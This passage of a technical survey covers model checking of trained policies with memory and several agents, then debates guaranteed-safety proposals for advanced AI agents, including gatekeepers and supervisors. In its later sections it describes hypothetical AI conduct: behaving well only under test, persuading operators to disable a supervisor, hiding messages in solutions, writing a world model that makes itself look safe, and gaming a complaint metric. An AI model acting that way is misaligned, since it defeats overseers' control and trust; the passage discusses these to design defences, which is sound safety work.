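Sceptics doubt that a probability computed before deployment can be strong evidence of safety, partly because it depends on the environment model. In earlier work discussed by Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli argue that traditional assurance is inadequate for systems that keep adapting, and they call for continuous monitoring and fail-safe transitions. If a policy keeps learning in deployment, the first update makes the computed probability out of date. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a guarantee should cover the policy, the policy together with its environment, or a whole set of possible environments.

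The delivery vehicle example supports using the probability as one piece of evidence about safety, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The vehicle's PRISM results met all three requirements, but its results in targeted tests did not, and Imrie and colleagues advised returning to an earlier stage of development. A safety case also needs evidence for the other parts of the full sentence, such as records of where missions actually start and tests of the sensor code.

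Aviation regulators have begun to write rules for machine learning, but not yet for policies trained by reinforcement learning. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the news site Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning to a later extension. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In an earlier concept paper on machine learning, EASA listed uncertainty and "unintended behaviour" among the problems to solve, but said its objectives were not yet definitive guidance. The 2025 proposal therefore does not settle how much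 weight a manufacturer could place on a model-checked failure probability for a reinforcement-learning policy.

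## Policies with memory, partial observation or several agents

Most of the methods so far assume that the policy receives the full state, remembers nothing and acts alone, but many trained policies don't fit this description. A robot's camera can't show what is behind a wall, so designers often give the policy a memory of earlier observations. The robot may also share its space with other trained agents.

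Partial observation alone does not prevent model checking. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with a function *O* that gives the observation *z* = *O*(*s*) in each state *s*. The policy receives only *z*, but the model checker still has access to *s*. It can query the network with *O*(*s*) and continue from *s*, as in the tests with faulty sensors. Finding the best policy, however, is undecidable in general, as Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) point out in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. An engineer may therefore be able to compare the trained policy only with the maximum for policies that receive the full state, which a policy that receives only *z* may be unable to reach.

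### Memory as part of the state

The usual construction of the chain fails for policies with memory. In an example from Carr and colleagues, an agent starts with equal probability in one of three states, all of which produce the observation "blue". It has to reach a target with probability at least 0.9. Always choosing "up" works from only one of the three states. A policy that alternates between "up" and "down" meets the requirement, but it has to remember its last move. A program that reset this memory before every query would get "up" each time and compute a probability of 1/3 for reaching the target.

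The remedy, adding the memory to the state, is simplest for a finite-state controller, a policy with a finite set of memory values. In memory value *n*, after observation *z*, it picks action *a* with probability δ(*a* | *n*, *z*) and moves to memory value *n′* with probability η(*n′* | *n*, *z*). Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the induced chain on pairs of a state and a memory value:

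$$P\bigl((s,n),(s',n')\bigr)=\eta(n'\mid n,z)\sum_a \delta(a\mid n,z)\cdot Tr(s,a,s'),\qquad z=O(s).$$

A model checker solves this chain like any other, so the result is still exact. But 10,000 states and 64 memory values give up to 640,000 pairs, which would take COOL-MC about half an hour at its 2022 speed of 3 milliseconds per state.

Remembering whole observations takes far more computation. If a network receives the last five observations and there are 20 possible observations, there are 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible histories. The current state already determines the latest observation, so the memory only has to hold the other four. There can still be up to 10,000 × 20⁴ = 1.6 billion pairs of state and memory, which would take 56 days to compute. The real number may be much smaller, because many sequences of observations never occur.

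### From a recurrent network to a finite-state controller

A recurrent network stores its memory in a hidden state, a list of real numbers that it updates at every step. Even four 32-bit numbers have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations of values. A program can still follow every possible history exactly over a short horizon, but with 20 possible observations at each step, there may be ten trillion histories after ten steps.

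Carr and colleagues therefore replace the network with a finite-state controller that imitates it:

1. Train a recurrent network on sample runs.
2. Insert a bottleneck that compresses the hidden state to *B* numbers and rounds each to −1, 0 or 1. This leaves at most 3^*B* memory values.
3. Run the modified network in the model, and record the actions it chooses and how its memory values follow one another.
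4. Build a controller from these records, combine it with the POMDP and check the resulting chain with PRISM or Storm.
5. If the controller violates the requirement, examine the states responsible. If its choices there are nearly random, train the network on more runs from those states. Otherwise, allow more memory.

In the main test, an agent has to cross a square grid without hitting fixed obstacles or one that moves at random, and it can perceive only nearby obstacles. The table compares the extracted controllers with a version of PRISM that searches for the best policy directly.

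| Grid | States | PRISM's solver | Extracted controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 1,088 | 0.93 (1,035 s) | 0.92 (160 s) |
| 5×5 | 2,725 | out of memory | 0.95 (312 s) |
| 10×10 | 49,060 | out of memory | 0.85 (2,561 s) |
| 20×20 | 798,040 | out of memory | 0.98 (8,173 s) |
| 30×30 | 4,045,840 | out of memory | 0.97 (61,350 s) |

On the 5×5 grid, model checking took only 2.2 of the 312 seconds, and training took two thirds of the time. On a 40×40 grid, building and checking the chain took so long that the run exceeded its limit of about 28 hours.

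Adding memory values helped up to a point, usually between six and eight. The earlier method in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) used hand-designed memory structures. With that method, going from two to eight memory values on the 10×10 grid increased the chain from 475,053 to 1,900,197 states but left the success probability at 0.83. Hand-designed memory could also be a poor fit for a larger task. In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, a controller extracted from a network crossed an unmarked 25×25 grid in 35 moves on average, compared with 531 for the hand-designed one.

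The rounding can merge histories that the original network treats differently, and Carr and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees do not directly carry over to the network. The probability is exact if an engineer deploys the controller, but it is not a bound for the original network, which may do better or worse.

### What a small memory loses

Carr and colleagues trained their networks to imitate a policy that knew the full state. Hudák and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead. They then trained a second network, with a memory limited to a fixed number of values, to copy the first, and extracted a controller from the copy. Training took about 23 minutes and extraction took between 2 and 8 minutes.

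The table compares the original network's success probability, estimated from at least 512 simulated runs, with the controller's computed probability. The last column gives the results for SAYNT, a leading solver that uses the model to search for controllers.

| Task | States | Network, simulated | Controller, computed | SAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
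| Drone | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

These controllers had only three memory values, so they lost little by giving up the network's continuous memory on these tasks. The loss was larger when one controller had to work in many environments. In a task with 7,056 possible models, the gap between the network and its controller grew as the network improved. A copy with continuous memory performed as well as the original, which indicates that the limited memory caused the gap.

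For such families of models, Hudák and colleagues compute the controller's lowest success probability on any model. The result is exact for the listed models and covers some uncertainty about the environment. In a drone task with 3,200 models, the average worst-case probability was 0.59, compared with 0.01 for the previous best method, which was limited to a single memory value because it required so much computation.

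### Estimating bad decisions over hidden states

To get a sound bound for the recurrent network itself, a verifier has to enclose every hidden state that can occur, and these enclosures grow quickly. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) gives a toy example in which the network adds each input to its memory. If every input may be off by 1 in either direction, the range for the memory is 2 wide after one step and 4 after two, and it would be 200 wide after a hundred. In larger networks, the enclosure also includes combinations of values that no real history produces, so the verifier may report failures that can't happen.

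Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, estimates how common bad decisions are in one fixed environment state, such as a robot standing next to an obstacle. Specifically, it estimates the share of the hidden states possible there that would make the network choose a bad action. The method draws hidden states at random, and a classifier trained on hidden states recorded during the network's training predicts which of them are possible. The method then counts how many of those lead to bad actions.

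The table gives results with a million samples and a stated confidence of 99%. In the box-pushing task, two agents have to push a box together. The slower method uses the same classifier but analyses the hidden states without sampling.

| Task | Hidden units | Share of bad decisions | Time | Slower method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4×4 | 4 | 1.42% ± 1.00 | 0.03 s | 1.43% (216 s) |
| Navigation, 8×8 | 8 | 13.37% ± 1.05 | 0.02 s | 13.01% (1,051 s) |
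| Navigation, 16×16 | 12 | 0.79% ± 2.61 | 0.02 s | no result in 45 min |
| Box pushing, 10×10 | 16 | 1.18% ± 1.76 | 0.02 s | not applicable |
| Box pushing, 20×20 | 32 | 1.73% ± 2.12 | 0.05 s | not applicable |

The classifier is essential. Without it, the estimate for the smallest task was 23.87%, mostly because of hidden states that never occur. In the last three rows, the margin is larger than the estimate, so these results are compatible with there being no bad decisions.

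The margins may also be too small. They include the classifier's error rate over all the hidden states in its test set, but the estimate uses only the hidden states the classifier accepts, about one in eight in the navigation tasks. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier was wrong in 1.6% of test cases. If it is wrong equally often on the random samples, up to 13% of the accepted hidden states could be impossible. The result is therefore best treated as an estimate without a guarantee.

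Like the violation rate, it concerns single decisions, not whole runs, and it weights all accepted hidden states equally. For several agents, the method reports the highest share for any one agent. If ten agents each independently had a 1.7% probability of making a bad decision, the probability that at least one would do so would be 16%.

### Several trained agents as one policy

Checking agents separately can miss failures caused by their interactions. For example, two robots may each avoid every wall and still collide in a doorway. Marzari and colleagues consider it an open problem to determine when separate checks are enough. The alternative is to put all the agents into one model.

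Gross (2023), in *Turn-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, does this for agents that take turns. The state includes a variable for whose turn it is, and a small program passes the state to that agent's network. Together the networks form one policy, so COOL-MC can build one Markov chain and compute the probability. This version follows only each network's most probable action, so the result is exact for agents that always take that action.

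| Game | Agents | Question | Result | Chain states | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon battle, 5 health points each | 2 | first agent wins | 0.34 | 213 | 14 s |
| Pokémon battle, 20 health points | 2 | first agent uses its healing potion | 0.65 | 6,720 | 401 s |
| Coin collecting | 3 | agents collide | 0.36 | 199 | 47 s |
| Choice between two gambles | 25 | first agent is eliminated | 0 | 50 | 5 s |
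| Choice between two gambles | 100 | first agent is eliminated | 0 | 100 | 296 s |

With all choices left open, the second Pokémon model has 31.5 million states, and Storm ran out of memory. For a full battle starting at 100 health points, COOL-MC didn't finish within 24 hours.

The result for 100 agents is less impressive than the number of agents suggests, because the chain has only 100 states. The chain is probably this small because every agent avoids the riskier gamble and stays in the game, so little changes except whose turn it is. Agents that behaved less uniformly could produce a much larger chain.

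If agents move at the same time and choose independently, the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual probabilities. Each agent's memory also multiplies the number of possible states. With 10,000 environment states, two agents with 64 memory values each produce up to 41 million combinations, and a third such agent raises this to 2.6 billion.

### Another agent as an opponent

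The chain describes the other agents as they were trained. If a competitor may replace its network, or a human driver takes its place, the engineer can leave that agent's choices open and assume the worst. With the trained policy π still fixed, the failure probability satisfies

$$x(s)=\begin{cases}\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}Tr(s,a,s')\,x(s') & \text{on the trained agent's turn,}\\[4pt] \max_b\sum_{s'}Tr(s,b,s')\,x(s') & \text{on the opponent's turn.}\end{cases}$$

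Suppose a car controlled by a trained policy enters a crossing as another car approaches. The chance of a collision is 0.1% if the other car yields and 20% if it doesn't. If the other car's network makes it yield 95% of the time, the collision probability is 1.1%. If its behaviour is unknown, the worst-case probability is 20%.

Marzari and colleagues warn that strategic opponents fundamentally change what verification means and how tractable it is. Verification becomes only moderately harder if the trained policy is fixed, because only the opponent has choices left and the model is an ordinary MDP. A model checker can then compute the worst case exactly if the larger model fits in memory. In Gross's gambling game, leaving every agent's choices open produced 100.7 million states with 23 agents, and 24 agents were too many. Finding the best policy against the opponent as well turns the problem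 into a stochastic game, for which tools such as PRISM-games exist.

The opponent in this calculation knows the full state, including any memory the trained policy has. A real opponent usually knows less, so for such opponents the result is a sound upper bound that may be too pessimistic.

Testing against a particular opponent gives a bound in the other direction, because the worst opponent is at least as harmful as any tested one. *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021) checked an agent against moving adversaries, some designed by hand and one that learned. The learning adversary was the most harmful and withstood the defences added to the agent's training, and the model checker found the agent unsafe in all four scenarios. These results are enough to reject the agent, but if it had passed, a stronger adversary might still have defeated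 it.

### Pairwise checks for communicating drones

Larger teams usually need approximations. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, study five to seven drones that send each other messages. They replace each network with a decision tree, translate the trees into PRISM and check the drones in pairs. The chance of any collision is at most the sum over all pairs:

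$$P(\text{any collision})\;\le\;\sum_{i<j}P(\text{drones } i \text{ and } j \text{ collide}).$$

Seven drones form 21 pairs, and the sum over these pairs is 0.41%, below the 1% limit. For three drones, Farooq and Iqbal could also check the whole team in one model, which gave 0.10%, compared with 0.12% from the sum over pairs.

The inequality is sound, but the probabilities put into it are estimates. The trees choose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of test cases. If that rate held throughout a 200-step run, each drone's tree would disagree with its network on about four steps. When checking a pair, Farooq and Iqbal also represent the other drones by random behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs. They do not claim that their model is conservative, so the total is neither exact nor a sound bound.

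In their error analysis, they also wrongly conclude that the total would stay well below 1% even with errors in the pairwise probabilities. They estimate that these errors could add up to 1.68 percentage points, which would raise the computed 0.41% to 2.09%.

Simulations gave a collision probability of 0.38% for seven drones, so the computed figure is probably close. Farooq and Iqbal suggest using probability ranges for the neighbouring drones to obtain a sound bound. That bound would hold for the decision trees, but the original networks would still need a separate argument.

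## Whether the approach can reach advanced AI agents

An advanced AI agent, such as a language model that browses the web, runs code and sends messages, is much harder to model than a drone or a taxi. Its memory holds thousands of words of text, and nobody has written down the probabilities that govern its environment. Some researchers still want developers to give a bound on the probability of harm before such an agent is deployed, while others think no such bound could be trusted.

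### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of powerful AI should have to show a quantitative safety guarantee, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. The guarantee has three components, which correspond closely to those of a model-checking study:

| Component | What it describes | Counterpart in the sepsis study |
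|---|---|---|
| World model | how the AI's actions affect the world | the 717-state MDP |
| Safety specification | which effects are acceptable | a PCTL limit on the probability of death |
| Verifier | evidence that the AI meets the specification in the model | Storm, applied to the induced chain |

The verifier may return a proof that a violation never happens, a sound upper bound on its probability or, if neither is possible, an estimate that converges as computing time grows. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only level 8 and above strong enough. Tests and automated attacks are at levels 1 to 5, and a sound bound on the failure probability is at level 9. Martinez Suñe, who now works on the UK programme described below, replied to a critic that the approach does not require a failure rate of 0%, because the specification can contain probabilities.

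Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone is too weak. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only then.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who also worked on the 2024 proposal, had gone further in a 2023 paper on provably safe systems. They start with simple sensors, memory and processors that have proofs based on physics, then combine them into larger systems whose proofs build on those of the parts. The hardware matters because attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Omohundro accepted that verifying today's language models directly is unlikely to be practical. Instead, the AI would submit each solution with a proof that it meets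 the specification, and a small program called the gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could affect anything.

### The UK programme's move towards software

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this proposal through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme launched by Dalrymple that runs until the end of 2027. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show AI working in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees, in order to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

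The programme has since moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the needed skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, writes in the May 2026 plan (in *Safeguarded AI*) that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

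According to the December 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices.

Software suits formal proof because the rules of a programming language can be stated exactly. Success there would be evidence that AI reduces the effort of producing proofs, but it would be little evidence about environments whose probabilities someone has to estimate. The programme's theoretical work still covers such environments, and includes supermartingale certificates and limits on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Earlier projects on physical systems, such as one on pharmaceutical supply chains,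 are continuing.

### Can anyone write the model?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, made the sceptical case in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. One of his objections is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is a serious problem for methods that analyse the weights, but not for exact computation on a Markov chain or for a gatekeeper, since neither involves analysing them.

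Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the world model is harder to answer. Even with a proof relative to a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort on asking directly what could go wrong and why.

Writing the specification is difficult too, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a chatbot's advice does harm depends on who receives it and what they do next. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable substitute, such as the number of complaints, may track harm well until an AI optimises for it, for example by discouraging people from complaining.

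Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing down a model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include uncertainty about its own accuracy, but even a small error at each step can make the guarantee useless over a long run.

They also argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated plan for taking control would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because the AI's model has to be accurate only for the course of action it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every course of action it could take, in a form that people can check.

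For human behaviour, they suggest listing a set of possible reactions and requiring safety for all of them. It is hard to keep this set small enough to be useful. If the model allows every possible reaction to a message, some reaction leads to harm whatever the message says. The model is then sound but useless, because its upper bound on the probability of harm is 1. Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on Ammann's reply, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models of this kind are feasible.

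The dispute over machines that synthesise DNA shows how much depends on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that it is enough to check whether any protein of a virus could help it enter a human cell. This check would also block some useful gene therapies, and it covers only infection, so a sequence that codes for a toxin could pass. Omohundro proposes a list of approved sequences drawn up by a biosafety board. A program can verify that a sequence is on the list without modelling any biology, but the machine can't make a new sequence until the board approves it.

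Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open, and that it does not suit problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She thinks it is more promising for electricity grids, supply chains and other areas with solid science behind them. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite these closed areas when they discuss feasibility but cite general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much of the useful work of AI agents falls within well-understood areas, and another commenter asked Ammann's side to estimate that share.

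### Small language models as policies

The most direct evidence comes from the October 2025 experiments in which Gross and colleagues used language models with fixed random seeds as policies and built the Markov chains these policies induce.

The table gives the time taken to build and check some of these chains. The last column estimates the time for a million states if the time per state stays the same.

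| Language model | Task | Chain states | Time | A million states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n | Frozen Lake | 17 | 3 s | 2 days |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Frozen Lake | 17 | 13 s | 9 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5 billion weights) | Frozen Lake | 17 | 15,276 s | 28 years |
| Llama 3.2 | Stock Market | 691 | 678 s | 11 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Stock Market | unknown | stopped after 5 hours | unknown |

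DeepSeek-R1 was the smallest model but by far the slowest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. It took about 15 minutes per state, so in five hours it would have covered only about 20 states of the stock-market task. Leading agents also reason at length, so this row is more relevant to them.

Query time alone is not a fundamental barrier, because the program can query many states at once. At one second per query, a million states would take 11.6 days one at a time, but under three hours with a hundred copies of the model. At DeepSeek's speed, a hundred copies would take about 15 weeks.

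The policies were mostly poor. In the stock-market task, Llama 3.2 went bankrupt with probability 0.15, while the trained network never did. In the taxi task, three of the five language models were certain to run out of fuel. DeepSeek never ran out, but its chain had only six states, and it gave two faulty answers. If the program replaced those answers with a default action, as it does when it finds no valid action, DeepSeek's perfect score may be due as much to the default as to the model.

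Gross and colleagues had to fix the seeds because the software that ran the models did not reveal their output probabilities. With these, the probability of an action would be the total probability of all answers that name it:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_{w:\,O(w)=a}P\bigl(w\mid I(s)\bigr),$$

where *I*(*s*) is the prompt, *w* a possible answer and *O*(*w*) the action extracted from it. If the model answers with one word, this takes only a few evaluations of the network, and the weighted chain for stochastic policies gives the exact result. If the model reasons first, the sum runs over every possible line of reasoning, so a program can only estimate it from samples.

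### Text generation as a Markov chain

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It draws each token from a probability distribution that depends on the text so far. Text generation is therefore itself a Markov chain, with one state for each possible text. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, check a small part of this chain:

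1. Start with a prompt and compute the probability of every possible next token.
2. Keep the likeliest tokens until they cover a set share of the probability, such as 80%, or until there are 15 of them.
3. Send the remaining probability to a terminal state, "rest".
4. Repeat the first three steps for each new text until it is, say, five tokens longer than the prompt.
5. Score every text, for example by counting male and female words, and use Storm to compute the probability of a given score.

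The approach relies on a few tokens having most of the probability. The top three tokens had more than 90% of it on average across 153 prompts for the Gemma models, but the probability was spread more widely for Llama 2.

Within five tokens of the prompt "The player won because", Mistral 7B had a 3.65% probability of producing text that leaned male and a 0.30% probability of producing text that leaned female. The larger of the two chains had 260,351 states and took about 13.5 hours to process: 23,023 seconds to encode and 25,751 to build and check. In another test, Gemma 7B had a 33% probability of continuing the opening words of *Lolita* with text closely matching the novel, compared with 6% for the smaller Gemma 2B.

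These figures are exact only for the shortened process. If the retained tokens cover 80% of the probability at every step, the complete five-token texts have a total probability of only 0.8⁵ = 33%, and the other 67% ends in "rest". For the full language model, 3.65% is therefore a lower bound on the probability of male-leaning text. Storm could also compute an upper bound by counting "rest" as male-leaning:

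`P=? [ F ("male" | "rest") ]`

This could be as high as about 71%, so the chain is weak evidence about the full model unless it covers much more of the probability. The results also depend on the prompt. Replacing "player" with a near-synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" changed the probability of male-leaning text considerably.

As texts get longer, there are quickly too many to list. The Mistral chain contains roughly 200,000 different five-token texts, so with similar branching it would contain about 40 billion ten-token texts.

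The method also checks only what the model writes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, a specification can relate inputs to outputs but not to outcomes. For example, the chain can give the probability that a model writes a certain command, but not the probability that the command deletes a hospital's records.

### The size of an agent's memory

The language models that Gross and colleagues used as policies received a fresh prompt in every state. A typical agent also keeps a record of its earlier steps, and this record becomes part of the state, like the memory of a recurrent network. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a record of 1,000 tokens can take

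$$100{,}000^{1{,}000}=10^{5{,}000}$$

values. Hardly any of these would ever occur, but the reachable ones are still far too many. If the environment can respond in just two ways at each step, a hundred steps already produce up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, different records. Faster language models would not solve this.

Simulation avoids the problem because each run stores only its own record. At 100 steps per run and one second per step, the 18,445 runs needed for an error of 0.01 would take about three weeks, though running many copies in parallel could shorten this. However, simulation needs a realistic environment. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in use, which Dalrymple and colleagues doubt for advanced AI.

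### A bound that holds for any agent

The supervisor that Ammann proposes does not need to analyze the agent's weights or memory. In a design called black-box simplex, a capable but unverified controller runs the system as long as a simple backup controller could still bring it to safety. Before each action, a supervisor checks whether the backup could still do so afterwards.

For a finite model, this gives a bound on the failure probability. Let *h*(*s*) be the probability that the backup fails if it takes over in state *s*, and call *s* recoverable if *h*(*s*) ≤ δ. The supervisor allows an action only if every state it can lead to is recoverable. Otherwise it switches to the backup for good. If the run starts in a recoverable state, then

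$$P(\text{failure})\le\delta$$

for every possible agent. While the agent is in control, each step ends in a recoverable state, and a failure state is never recoverable because its value of *h* is 1. When the backup takes over, the run is still in a recoverable state, so the backup fails with probability at most δ.

The agent can have any size and any memory, and can even be hostile. A model checker only has to compute *h* from the chain that the backup induces. This can be quick if the backup is a simple program. In the collision benchmark, Storm solved a chain with a million states in under four minutes. If the agent regains control after each rescue, the bound is δ times the number of takeovers. With δ = 0.001 and 20 takeovers a day, the daily failure probability is at most 2%.

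The guarantee requires a backup that can make the situation safe. A backup can stop a delivery robot, but it cannot recall a message that someone has already read. If noise can push the system into any state, the strict rule would block every action. The supervisor then has to accept a small risk at each step, and these risks add up.

The supervisor also has to know the true state, and the model has to include every way the agent can cause harm. If the agent persuades an operator to switch off the supervisor, the bound no longer applies. This matters because the agents Ammann proposes to contain this way include some that can exploit human psychology. To stop an AI from hiding messages in its solutions, she suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its response would convey at most one bit.

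### Limiting or simplifying the agent

Another option is to restrict the agent to a task with a complete model. If an agent can act on a blood bank only through an order form, it is an unknown policy in the platelet MDP. The model checker can compute the highest probability of a shortage over all policies without querying the agent. At first this worst case will be useless, because the policies include one that never orders anything and so empties the store. Engineers would have to add rules to the form, such as a minimum order when stocks are low, until the worst case is acceptable. Each rule leaves less for the agent to decide, and with a strict enough form, a much simpler program might work just as well.

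A less restrictive approach uses samples to estimate a range for the probability of the agent taking each action in a state, and puts these ranges into an interval MDP. This gives tighter bounds than assuming worst-case behavior, but it fails if the agent behaves differently in use than it did during sampling.

Engineers could also try to extract readable rules from the network and verify those. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as one possible route, but warn that a good policy may be far more complex than its environment. For example, a program that plays chess well is much longer than the rules of chess.

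### AI-written proofs and models

Until recently, the effort needed to produce proofs was a strong objection to the approach. Formally verified software such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, took a great deal of expert labour. In early 2025, Ammann noted that AI success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI now produces machine-checked proofs of far harder theorems, so the effort is a much weaker reason to reject the approach than it was in 2024.

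The objection about the world model remains. A machine-checked proof of PRISM's first result for the handover robot would have been correct, but the real robot failed far more often than the result predicted because the model was wrong. Hatfield-Dodds had already welcomed AI-written, verified software and denied only that it could replace other safety work.

AI might also help build the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having language models write it as a probabilistic program, which people can read and correct, and expect the main difficulty to be making its predictions accurate. AI could also search for cases where two proposed specifications conflict, so that people can decide which one they meant.

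An AI that writes models is harder to contain than one that writes proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a proof-writing system only on mathematics and computer science, so that it learns little about the world. An AI that models a hospital has to know about hospitals, and a misaligned one could write a model in which its own behaviour looks safe, which a proof checker would not detect. Ammann writes that as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme plan also leaves open how far engineers can rely on AI for this work.

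### Results that would change minds

Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project. A convincing demonstration would give a language-model agent tools, memory and a real-world task, with a supervisor that can block its actions. The engineers would finalize the model and publish a bound before the trial, such as a failure probability of at most 1% per run. About 300 independent runs without a failure would support that bound with 95% confidence. Because the bound should hold for any agent, some runs should use an agent instructed to cause failures, and those runs alone would have to support the bound with 95% confidence. The engineers would also have to report how often the supervisor blocked useful actions, because a supervisor could prevent failures by blocking everything.

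If such demonstrations succeeded in several areas, including some that involve people, it would be hard to argue that useful world models are impossible. Verified software from ARIA's eight projects would do less to change sceptics' minds, because many of them already expect formal methods to work on software.

The case for the approach would weaken if models with realistic uncertainty kept giving bounds close to 1, or if supervised agents kept causing harm in ways the models left out. It would also weaken if the safe versions of most valuable tasks needed so many restrictions that an ordinary program could do the work.
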